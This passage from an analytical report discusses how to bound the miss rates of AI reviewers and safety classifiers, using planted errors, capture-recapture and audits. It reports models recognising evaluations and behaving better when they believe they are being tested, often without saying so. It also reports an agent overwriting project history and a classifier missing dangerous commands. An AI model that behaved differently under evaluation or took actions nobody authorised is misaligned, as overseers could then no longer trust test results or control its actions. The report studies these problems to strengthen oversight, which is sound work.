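A trial that contains many defects can make human inspectors look better than they are. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for targets and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when targets appeared in 50 per cent of the images, and 30 per cent of them when targets appeared in only 1 per cent of the images, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

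*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies in which radiologists and TSA officers, despite their training, also missed more targets when targets were rare. The size of the effect in daily work is less certain. In the Australian study described earlier, testing radiologists on many more cancers made little difference to their decisions.

People who seldom see a target may miss more of them because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which resembles raising an AI reviewer's threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in how much evidence people require. Attention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials.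 The paper attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right. These bursts also increased false alarms, which is consistent with people becoming more willing to report a target.

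This makes the bridge trial's miss rate of 35 per cent seem too low, because the specimens contained far more cracks than an inspector would normally see, and most of the inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks before. Projected threats also make threats more common and may keep screeners alert. A miss rate measured with them therefore applies to screeners who continue to see projections, and could be too low for the same people after an airport switched the software off.

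An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier cases cannot become less vigilant after a long run of sound ones, so testing it on a set with many defects should not distort its miss rate in this way. This is less certain if the reviewer sees many cases in one session, or if its developers adjust its threshold in response to complaints about false alarms.

### Comparing the professions

The table compares the main sources of evidence, including those for radiologists.

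| Evidence | What it measures | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of screened patients | Miss rate for cancers that doctors diagnose in time to count | A screening programme, and individual radiologists only roughly |
| Radiology test sets | Miss rate for the test cancers | A named radiologist |
| Fraud after Andersen's collapse | Lower limit on the share of fraud that stays hidden | Everyone who might expose fraud |
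| Inspection of audit files | Proxy: share of selected audits with too little evidence | A named audit firm |
| Trials with known cracks | Miss rate for cracks of each size in the test | A named inspector using a given method |
| Covert airport tests | Miss rate for the smuggled test items | A whole checkpoint |
| Projected threat images | Miss rate for the inserted images | A named screener |

Test sets, crack trials, covert tests and projected threats give true miss rates, because someone knows where every defect is. But those rates apply only to the defects in the test. Following up patients uses real defects and comes close to a true miss rate for a whole programme, though it takes years. The Andersen study also uses real defects, but it depends on assumptions nobody can fully check. Audit inspections give the weakest evidence about misses, even though the PCAOB publishes a precise percentage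 for each firm every year.

Employers often rely on evidence about a profession when they decide whether to trust one of its members. NASA does this openly for some standard inspection methods. It sets flaw sizes large enough that most certified inspectors should meet the 90 per cent requirement, and does not require each inspector to take a detection trial. This is reasonable if the flaw sizes leave enough margin for the weaker inspectors. That margin may have to be wide, because the 30 inspectors in the Purdue trial had detection rates ranging from 31 to 86 per cent, even though all of them had the required training.

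One version of an AI reviewer corresponds to one named inspector. Thousands of copies can work at once with the same weights, instructions and thresholds, so a trial of one copy is evidence about all of them. Evidence that AI reviewers in general, or the same company's other reviewers, perform well is more like a professional qualification. It doesn't show how much this version differs from the others.

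## Can planted errors supply the missing evidence?

Planted errors can supply as many defective cases as an assessor needs, however rare defects are in ordinary work. Planting 299 serious errors takes 299 edits, instead of the millions of reviews needed to find that many real ones. But, as in the trials with known cracks, the resulting miss rate applies only to the planted errors, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

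### Fault seeding

Software engineers have called this technique fault seeding since the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and compares it to the methods biologists use to count fish. The aim was to estimate how many bugs a program contained. Someone adds known bugs, and a tester who doesn't know what they are looks for bugs of any kind. If the tester finds the same share of the original bugs as of the planted ones, then

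original bugs = original bugs found / share of planted bugs found

In the report's example, a program has 80 original bugs and 20 planted ones. The tester finds 25 bugs, of which 6 are planted. That is 30 per cent of the planted bugs, so the 19 original bugs found give an estimate of about 63 original bugs in total. If the tester had found 5 planted bugs and 20 original ones, the estimate would have been exactly 80.

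The formula assumes that planted and original bugs are equally hard to find. The report acknowledges that some bugs are consistently hard to find, which would make the estimate too low. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling", but says a prediction with known weaknesses is better than a guess. An assessor who measures an AI reviewer's miss rate with planted errors makes the same assumption.

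### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study that used planted commands to compare Claude Code's command classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the coding agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did no harm. The table compares the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the two disagreement counts, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

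| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86 per cent of the commands and the classifier missed 11 per cent. If the commands count as independent cases, the 95 per cent interval for the classifier's miss rate runs from about 9 to 13 per cent, much narrower than the 8 to 30 per cent from the 52 real dangerous actions.

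The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

The study's participants were paid testers working on code that was not their own. Developers protecting their own projects might be more careful, so 86 per cent may be too high for them. For the classifier's miss rate, the sample of commands matters more than the sample of people, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands the study used. If there were only 20, each used about 53 times, the classifier's 116 misses could come mostly from two of them. The interval would then be far too narrow, because reusing a command does not enlarge the sample of commands, just as having 30 inspectors examine the same 70 cracks does not enlarge the sample of cracks.

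The research vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. Only a very large bias in the design could reverse a result of 800 to 6. Bias could more easily affect the 11 per cent figure, which depends on how obvious the chosen commands were.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

In a benchmark published in November 2026, Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in papers to measure miss rates for separate types of error. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and had an AI agent make three faulty copies of each. Each copy normally contained one citation error, one numerical error, one mathematical error and one general error, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. There were 357 planted errors in total. Twelve AI systems reviewed the copies, and a panel of three AI models from different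 companies judged whether each review had identified the errors.

The table gives the miss rates for GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions.

| Type of error | Astrophysics papers | Machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 82 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Numerical results | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Mathematics | 24 per cent | 9 per cent |
| General | 27 per cent | 16 per cent |
| All planted errors | 39 per cent | 19 per cent |

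The miss rate depended even more on the system than on the field. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 missed 40 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 88 per cent. Two smaller reviewers with publicly available weights missed at least 97 per cent in both fields.

The rate for each error type is based on only about 45 planted errors, but finding that many natural errors of each type would take far longer. The assessor still needs a reliable way to decide whether a review caught each error. The three AI judges were unanimous in 93.5 per cent of their first-round decisions, but Zubeldia and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with a person's on only one paper.

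### Wrong figures in financial briefs

An experiment from October 2026 shows that a reviewer's miss rate can depend on what it is told about the work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 8 of 25 planted errors with one lookup, 12 with three and all 25 with nine.

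In the main comparison, the reviewer chose how much to check. The prompt gave the time for a lookup as 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error as 10 hours. Of 40 briefs, 12 (30 per cent) contained a planted error. When the prompt gave that rate correctly, the reviewer caught all 12. When it gave the rate as 3 per cent, the reviewer missed 9, because in most cases it looked up nothing. Lijo reports the escape rate, which is the share of all briefs in which a wrong figure got through, as 22.5 per cent (9/40). The miss rate was 75 per cent (9/12).

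The samples are small, so catching 12 out of 12 errors gives an upper bound of 22 per cent on the miss rate, and missing 9 of 12 gives an interval from 43 to 95 per cent. Even so, the same reviewer did far worse on the same briefs because of one number in its prompt. A reviewer's miss rate can therefore depend on prevalence even without memory of earlier cases. An assessor who plants errors in a third of the cases must use the ordinary prompt and should not tell the reviewer how common the errors are.

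Lijo also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI system that drafted the briefs made no errors in 140 of them.

### Are planted errors easier to catch?

Planting an error often leaves traces that make it easier to notice. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on contradictions that an AI model had inserted into papers. People who rated 50 of these contradictions judged that 34 per cent did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. In Lijo's experiment, replacing one company's figure with another's left the same number in the brief twice. The reviewer caught 89 per cent of these errors when it made at least one lookup, compared with 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds.

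Even a small artefact in the test can invalidate a certificate. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) planted errors in the accounts of large US companies by changing one figure at a time. When the accounts showed exact figures, one AI model caught all 62 errors with no false alarms. By the earlier calculation, that would certify a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. But published accounts usually round their figures, and when Panda rounded them, the same model missed 13 of the 62 errors, or 21 per cent. Panda also tested fourteen models on correct accounts, and nine of them flagged at least 95 per cent of those accounts. A reviewer that flags almost everything is useless but would catch nearly every planted error, so the test also needs cases without errors.

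The largest reported gap between planted and real errors comes from code review. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from well-known software projects. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bugs caught with the share of flags that were correct. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

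Planting probably explains only part of this difference. The real changes were much longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with 5. Kumar and colleagues also automatically treated the sections that each fix changed as bugs, but the fixes included formatting changes and unrelated restructuring, so some of the "missed bugs" were probably not bugs. On a separate set of 50 real changes, for which people had selected the problems worth raising, the same model caught 56 of 136 problems, a miss rate of 59 per cent. Its score of 0.364 was still far below its score on planted bugs.

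Figures that Anthropic published in March 2026 also show a lower miss rate on synthetic cases than on real ones. Its command classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17 per cent of the 52 real dangerous actions. The upper confidence bound for the synthetic attempts is 7.1 per cent, which is below the entire confidence interval for the real actions. If the two miss rates were equal, a gap this large would arise less than 1 per cent of the time.

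In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's history. A synthetic data leak is less likely to come with such apparent consent. The same may be true of the commands in the August study, which replaced prompts in unrelated sessions. If so, the study's 11 per cent miss rate is too low for the agent's real mistakes.

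The March comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because the two sets also contained different kinds of dangerous actions. The classifier might have missed real data leaks as rarely as it missed synthetic ones.

### Reweighting by type of defect

An assessor can correct for a difference in the mix of defects by measuring each type separately and weighting the results:

miss rate = sum over types of (share of real defects × miss rate for that type)

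Zubeldia and colleagues planted nearly equal numbers of each type, so their overall rates describe a mix that may not occur in practice. Suppose that the real errors in a journal's astrophysics submissions are 70 per cent numerical, 20 per cent mathematical and 10 per cent citation errors. Using the miss rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would miss

0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 24 + 0.1 × 82 = 27 per cent

If citation errors made up 70 per cent and numerical errors 10 per cent, the reviewer would miss 64 per cent. The 1977 report on fault seeding proposed a similar refinement, which sorted bugs into classes by difficulty. One of its models required the assessor to know how the program's bugs were divided among the classes.

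The mix also affects how many planted errors are needed. Suppose that 70 per cent of real errors are numerical, and that a reviewer catches all 300 planted errors, 100 of each of the three types. Any errors it does miss could all be numerical, and only 100 tests covered that type. The upper bound on its overall miss rate is therefore 0.7 × 3/100, or 2.1 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent suggested by pooling all 300 tests. Planting the 300 errors in proportion to the real shares, as 210, 60 and 30, would lower the bound to 1 per cent.

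Reweighting cannot correct for a type that nobody planted. The benchmark leaves out missing control experiments, for instance. If these made up 10 per cent of real errors and the other three types kept their relative shares, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 24 to 34 per cent:

0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × (miss rate for missing controls)

This uncertainty matters most when the limit is strict. If unplanted types make up 2 per cent of real defects and the reviewer misses all of them, its overall miss rate is at least 2 per cent, even if it catches every defect of the planted types. To certify a limit of 1 per cent without assuming anything about the unplanted types, the assessor must show that they make up less than 1 per cent of real defects. By the rule of three, that takes a random sample of about 300 real defects, with every one turning out to be of a planted type. Certifying the limit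 without planting errors would take about the same number of real defects.

Those 300 defects can at least come from any reliable record of past errors, and the assessor can reuse them to design tests for other reviewers. But a type of error that usually escapes notice will be underrepresented in such a record, and if the reviewer also tends to miss that type, the reweighted miss rate will be too low.

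### When harder cases give a safe bound

Planted errors can give a valid upper bound on the miss rate for real errors even if they are harder to catch. Suppose that, for every type of error, the reviewer misses planted errors at least as often as real ones. If the assessor weights each type's planted miss rate by that type's share of real errors, an upper bound on the weighted average also holds for real errors. The drawback is that a good reviewer may fail because the test is harder than its actual work.

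Planted errors must be harder than real ones for the reviewer itself to catch, and people may not be able to judge whether they are. The classifier caught Anthropic's synthetic data leaks more often than the real actions, even though many of the synthetic leaks were disguised. Adversarial attacks aren't necessarily hard to catch either, because malicious actions can be easier to recognise than well-meant mistakes.

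A more convincing approach is to start with a real defect and remove clues. Panda's rounding is similar in that it leaves the error in place but gives the reviewer less exact figures for detecting it. We can reasonably expect a reviewer to miss at least as many errors in the rounded accounts as in the exact ones. Hiding a bug in a larger code change is less certain to make it harder to find. The best model in Kumar and colleagues' test did worst on the longest changes, but it did better on changes of 10 to 50 lines than on shorter ones, perhaps because the extra code gave useful context.

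Using data to prove that planted errors are harder to catch than real ones takes enough real defects to certify the reviewer directly. If a reviewer misses 20 per cent of the planted errors, the assessor needs enough real defects to show that it misses fewer than 20 per cent of those, and that result would certify the 20 per cent limit without any planted errors. The comparison saves work only if the assessor can assume that the planted errors will also be harder for later versions of the reviewer.

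### What if the reviewer recognises the test?

A planted test can also mislead if the reviewer works more carefully when it detects signs of a test. The evidence on this concerns AI models in general and shows that they increasingly recognise evaluations. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that signs of such awareness rose from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

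A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that tempted two versions of an Anthropic model to take an illegitimate shortcut. The newer version took it in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same statement made little difference to the older version, whose rate fell from 57 per cent to 53. The author calls these results tentative, but they suggest that an assessor should repeat the check for each version.

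The possible effect on a miss rate is easy to calculate. Suppose that a reviewer recognises a share r of the planted cases and catches every error in those, but misses errors in the other cases at its ordinary rate p. The test will then show a miss rate of

(1 − r) × p

If r is 80 per cent, a measured miss rate of 1 per cent means an ordinary miss rate of 5 per cent. If the reviewer caught all 299 planted errors, only about 60 would count as evidence, so the upper bound would be 5 per cent instead of 1. If the assessor doesn't know r, the test gives no useful bound on p. Reading the reviewer's explanations may not reveal r, since models often recognise a test without disclosing it. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that this awareness "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations" and becomes harder to detect as models improve.

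An assessor can reduce the problem by planting errors in the ordinary stream of work, as airports do with projected images of weapons. Only the error itself could then reveal the test. If the reviewer passes a planted error, someone must remove it before it does harm. The assessor can also run the same planted cases with and without telling the reviewer that they are a test. If the miss rate is lower when the reviewer is told, the rate measured without telling it is closer to its ordinary performance. If the miss rate stays the same, the reviewer may be equally careful in both situations, or it may have recognised the test without being told.

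## Can a second reviewer reveal what the first one missed?

A second reviewer can reveal defects the first one missed, but only those it catches itself. The overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. This estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated, but AI models often make the same mistakes.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Suppose that reviewers A and B check the same cases separately, and people confirm every flag. A finds 40 defects, B finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. If A is as likely to catch the defects B found as any others, B's 30 defects are a fair test of A. A caught 24 of them, or 80 per cent, so its miss rate is about 20 per cent. The 40 defects that A found are then about 80 per cent of the total, which must be about 50:

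total = found by A × found by B / found by both = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 defects, so both missed about 4.

Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count wild animals. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces it to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Fault seeding uses the same formula, with planted bugs in place of A's findings. Software engineers have also used capture-recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document, but *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) states that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors.

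When defects are rare, the method can save a great deal of checking, because people look only at flagged cases. The reviewer in the running example raises 1,090 flags per million cases, so with two such reviewers, people would have to check at most 6,540 of 3 million cases. The same saving is possible in medical screening. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* considers pairs of screening tests where doctors confirm the disease only in people with at least one positive result.

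The method does not reduce the number of defects needed, because A's miss rate is measured only on the defects that B found. Six misses in 30 give an upper bound of about 36 per cent. To certify a limit of 1 per cent, B would have to find 299 defects and A would have to catch them all. The estimated total is also uncertain. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), two classifiers flagged 49 and 56 of 2,000 prediction markets, with 30 in common. The formula, corrected for small samples, gives a total of 91, with a 95 per cent interval from 78 to 104.

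Now suppose there are another 50 defects that neither A nor B can see. The findings are still 40, 30 and 24, so the formula still gives a total of 50 and a miss rate of 20 per cent for A. In fact there are 100 defects and A has missed 60. Nothing in the two lists would show this, and the confidence intervals would not allow for it.

A milder version of the problem arises whenever some defects are harder to find than others. If B finds mostly obvious defects, A will catch a larger share of them than of all defects, so A's miss rate will look too low. In 1998 two researchers used the overlap between six search engines to estimate the size of the web. A later analysis, which allowed for some pages being harder to find, gave an estimate about 2.5 times as large.

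Capture-recapture can overstate a reviewer's miss rate if the two reviewers specialise in different defects. But where the main concern is that both miss the same defects, it gives stronger evidence that a reviewer is bad than that it is good. If reviewer A misses 40 per cent of the defects that reviewer B found, A probably misses at least 40 per cent overall.

### How often do AI models make the same errors?

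An experiment with planted errors shows how large the bias can be. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. In one round, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, of which 35 were the same. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 102 errors instead of 150. Claude's miss rate would appear to be 45 per cent, when it was really 63 per cent. (An automatic matcher, which Song did not check by hand, decided which errors each model had found.)

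A second copy of the same model would be a worse choice than a different model. On average, two Claude sessions both found 52 per cent of the errors that either found, compared with 46 per cent for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session.

Studies of other tasks also find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Still, on 98.4 per cent of those questions, at least one of the 15 models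 was right.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two reviewers, A and B, each missed 8 per cent of defects and shared misses to the same degree, both would miss 7.7 × 0.08 × 0.08, or 4.9 per cent of defects. B would catch 92 per cent of defects, including 3.1 per cent that A missed. Capture-recapture, which estimates A's miss rate from the defects B caught, would therefore put it at 3.3 per cent, less than half the true figure.

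Adding more reviewers may help little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how the sentences in each pair were logically related. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. People also disagreed with each other on many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible.

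The same doubt applies to a study of defective programs. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected 110 programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Three AI reviewers, each reading the programs several times, never flagged 57 of them, and six reviewers never flagged 32. But two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. If those programs did what their specifications asked, it isn't fair to say the reviewers missed a bug.

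It helps to choose a second reviewer that works differently from the first. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and smaller ones with publicly available weights. The smaller models were right about 66 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.07, a reviewer with a true miss rate of 8 per cent would appear to miss about 6.6 per cent, which is much closer to the true rate than 3.3 per cent. The second reviewer does not have to be as good as the first, provided that it finds enough defects and they are not unusually easy for the first to find.

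Ordinary code can also serve as the second reviewer. In another of Dong's tests, a rule-based checker flagged 92 of 140 faulty data tables and an AI reviewer flagged 65, with 45 in common. Capture-recapture would give a total of 133, slightly below the true 140. An assessor working with real defects would not know the true total, so they could not tell whether the estimate was this good or as poor as the one for Claude and GPT-5.4.

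### Estimating error rates without a reference standard

Capture-recapture still needs people to confirm the flags. Latent-class models skip that step by treating the true state of each case as unknown and estimating error rates from the reviewers' verdicts alone. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) presents an influential early method for two medical tests in two populations with different rates of disease.

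Suppose that two AI reviewers check code from two teams, one of which makes more mistakes. For each team, both reviewers flag a certain share of cases, only A flags some, only B flags some, and neither flags the rest. These four shares add up to 1, so each team provides three independent figures, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each reviewer, and a prevalence for each team. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the share that both flag is

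prevalence × (1 − A's miss rate) × (1 − B's miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × A's false alarm rate × B's false alarm rate

Similar equations hold for the other shares, and the six figures are just enough to solve for the six unknowns.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses the method and lists its three assumptions. The prevalence must differ between the populations, the tests must perform equally well in both, and their results must be independent once the true state is known. The second assumption would fail if one team's bugs were subtler than the other's. The third often fails in medicine, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains, because tests work in similar ways or detect severe disease more easily, and both reasons also apply to AI reviewers.

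When defects are rare, shared false alarms matter as well as shared misses. Two reviewers like the one in the running example would each catch 90 defects and raise 1,000 false alarms in a million cases. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 81 real defects and only one sound case. But if a tenth of one reviewer's false alarms are also the other's, both will flag about 100 sound cases as well as the 81 defects. Under a model that assumes independence, nearly all 181 shared flags would count as defects, when only about 81 are. Having people check those 181 cases would take little work and expose the problem, so there is seldom a good reason to skip confirmation entirely.

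Statisticians can relax the independence assumption, but only by making another assumption in its place. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) adapts latent-class models to repeated, correlated judgments by one AI model. A defect that the AI model misses every time produces the same verdicts as a sound case, so any estimate of how many such defects exist must come from the assumed distribution.

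Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without any such assumption, verdicts from any number of AI models are consistent with every prevalence of defects from 0 to 100 per cent. The models might produce the same pattern of verdicts for defective and sound cases, and the verdicts would then contain no information about which cases were defective. This remains possible even if we assume that defective cases get at least as many flags as sound ones.

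Outside evidence about a reviewer does narrow the range of possible prevalence. Suppose a reviewer flags 2 per cent of cases, and tests on known cases show that it catches at least half of the defects and flags at most 1 per cent of sound cases. Prevalence is then at most 2/0.5 = 4 per cent, and at least about 1 per cent, because false alarms can account for at most half of the flags. This is circular for an assessor who wants the miss rate, because showing that the reviewer catches at least half of the defects requires a sample of known defects.

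### When the auditor also misses defects

The random audits of passed cases described earlier assume that the auditor notices every defect in the sample. If so, 59 clean cases rule out a defect rate above 5 per cent. If the auditor notices only half of the defects, a defect rate of 5 per cent looks to the auditor like 2.5 per cent. The sample must then be large enough that

(1 − 0.5 × 0.05)^n ≤ 0.05

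which takes 119 cases. Mohl and colleagues planned their sample sizes this way, with about 75 transcripts for human graders, assumed to catch 80 per cent of flaws, and about 120 for AI scanners, assumed to catch 50 per cent. They also assumed that people would confirm every flaw found, so that false alarms would not count.

The auditor's overall catch rate may be too high for this calculation, because the first reviewer has already missed any defects among the passed cases. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found, but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed. An assessor using GPT-5.4's overall catch rate of 43 per cent would sample 139 cases to rule out a 5 per cent defect rate, but would need 193 at the 31 per cent it achieved on Claude's misses.

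If the auditor flags some of the passed cases, the share flagged is not the defect rate either. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) warns against the equivalent mistake in medicine and gives the necessary adjustments. The usual correction is

defect rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose an auditor flags 0.11 per cent of passed cases, has a false alarm rate of 0.10 per cent and catches half of the defects. Correcting for the false alarms and missed defects gives a defect rate of 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. If the false alarm rate is really 0.09 per cent, the corrected rate doubles to 1 in 2,500. When defects are rare, having people check the flags is usually safer than relying on the correction.

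A study of software faults shows what a careful audit by people can achieve when defects are fairly common. Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, used AI models to search 7,509 public bug reports and security records for one kind of failure in the software that runs AI systems. The models excluded 6,729 records. Two people then independently examined a random 600 of these without seeing the models' decisions, and found 4 that the models should have kept. Scaling up gives

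6,729 × 4/600 = 45

missed records, with a 95 per cent interval from 14 to 111. People confirmed 264 relevant reports among the records that the models kept, so the models found an estimated 264 out of 309, or 85 per cent, with an interval from 70 to 95 per cent. Their miss rate was therefore somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent.

The audit easily met its stated goal of showing that at least 95 per cent of the exclusions were correct, with a lower bound of 98.5 per cent. The same four misses also give a miss rate of up to 30 per cent, which sounds much less impressive. The researchers drew the 600 records in three batches of 200, which contained 0, 3 and 1 misses, so the first batch alone would have made the search look perfect.

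The interval also assumes that the two people overlooked no relevant records. They agreed on 592 of the 600 records before discussing them, which is reassuring, but they could have overlooked the same relevant ones. If they caught only 80 per cent of the relevant records in the sample, the estimated number of missed records would rise from 45 to 56 and the miss rate from 15 to 18 per cent. A sample of only 600 exclusions could contain misses because about 4 per cent of all the records were relevant.

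### Checking the riskiest cases more often

An audit finds more misses if people concentrate on the cases most likely to contain them. A program gives each passed case a risk score, and people check a larger share of the high-scoring cases. To correct for this uneven sampling, the assessor weights each defect found by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the Begg and Greenes correction.

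Suppose that a reviewer has passed 10,000 cases and people have time to check 1,000.

| Risk score | Passed cases | Checked | Defects found | Weight | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 27 | 2 | 54 |
| Low | 9,000 | 500 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 28 | | 72 |

If the reviewer had correctly flagged another 288 defects, its estimated miss rate would be 72 out of 360, or 20 per cent. Without the weights, 28 defects in 1,000 checks would give an estimate of 280 misses and a miss rate of 49 per cent. If the estimates in the table are right, a simple random audit would need about 1,700 checks to be equally precise.

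Mohl and colleagues' results show how much the weights can matter. The GPT-5.4 scanner caught 14 of the 20 confirmed cases of unclear answer formats, an unweighted miss rate of 30 per cent. The weighted rate given earlier is 75 per cent because the missed flaws came largely from transcripts that stood for many unread ones.

Large weights also make an estimate sensitive to individual defects. In the worked example, a quarter of the estimated misses come from one defect in the low-risk group. Finding one defect in 500 checks is consistent with anywhere from 1 to about 100 defects among the 9,000 low-risk cases.

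Checking the riskiest cases is a good way to find rare misses, but it gives little assurance that few others remain. Suppose that a risk score puts 9 of the 10 misses in the running example among the 10,000 riskiest passed cases. Checking all of those would find 9 misses, while a random audit of the same size would probably find none. But nearly 989,000 low-risk cases remain. If people check 10,000 of these at random and find nothing, there could still be about 297 defects among them by the rule of three. Counting the 9 already found, the reviewer could have missed as many as 306 of 396 defects, or 77 per cent. If the score comes from an AI model, the defects that are hardest for AI models to detect are likely to be in this low-risk group.

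### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses an AI model to label a large set of cases, and people's labels on a small random sample to correct the AI's errors. Suppose that an AI auditor labels 100,000 passed cases and calls 3 per cent of them defective. People label 1,000 of the same cases, chosen at random. In this sample the AI called 30 cases defective, while people found 20 defects: 18 of the AI's 30, and 2 that it had overlooked. The AI's rate was 1 percentage point too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 cases is 2 per cent:

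estimate = AI's rate on all cases + (people's rate − AI's rate) on the sample

The correction gives the right answer on average even if the AI is inaccurate, as long as the people label correctly and their sample is random. How much labelling it saves depends on how often the AI and the people disagree. Here they disagree on 14 cases out of 1,000, and people working without the AI would need to label about 1,380 cases to reach the same precision.

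This advantage disappears when the AI's false alarms greatly outnumber the defects, as in the earlier example of an AI labelling 3 million cases. The simple formula then gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the AI's labels would. A refined version gives the labels less weight when they are unreliable. For an AI labeller that performs like the reviewer in the running example, even the best weight would reduce the human labelling needed by only about 7 per cent. A small random sample would also probably contain no defects, and so would provide no information about the defects the AI misses.

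Kohli also cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues of a more general limit. If an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An assessor who would otherwise have to check 3 million cases to find 299 defects would still have to check at least 1.5 million.

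## When is a correctly calculated bound wrong?

A correctly calculated bound on a miss rate can still be wrong if the assumptions behind it are false. The bounds so far assume that cases are independent, that one fixed miss rate describes every defect, and that the tested defects come from the same mix as future ones. All three can easily fail for an AI reviewer, and the calculation would not show it.

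### Variants of one defect

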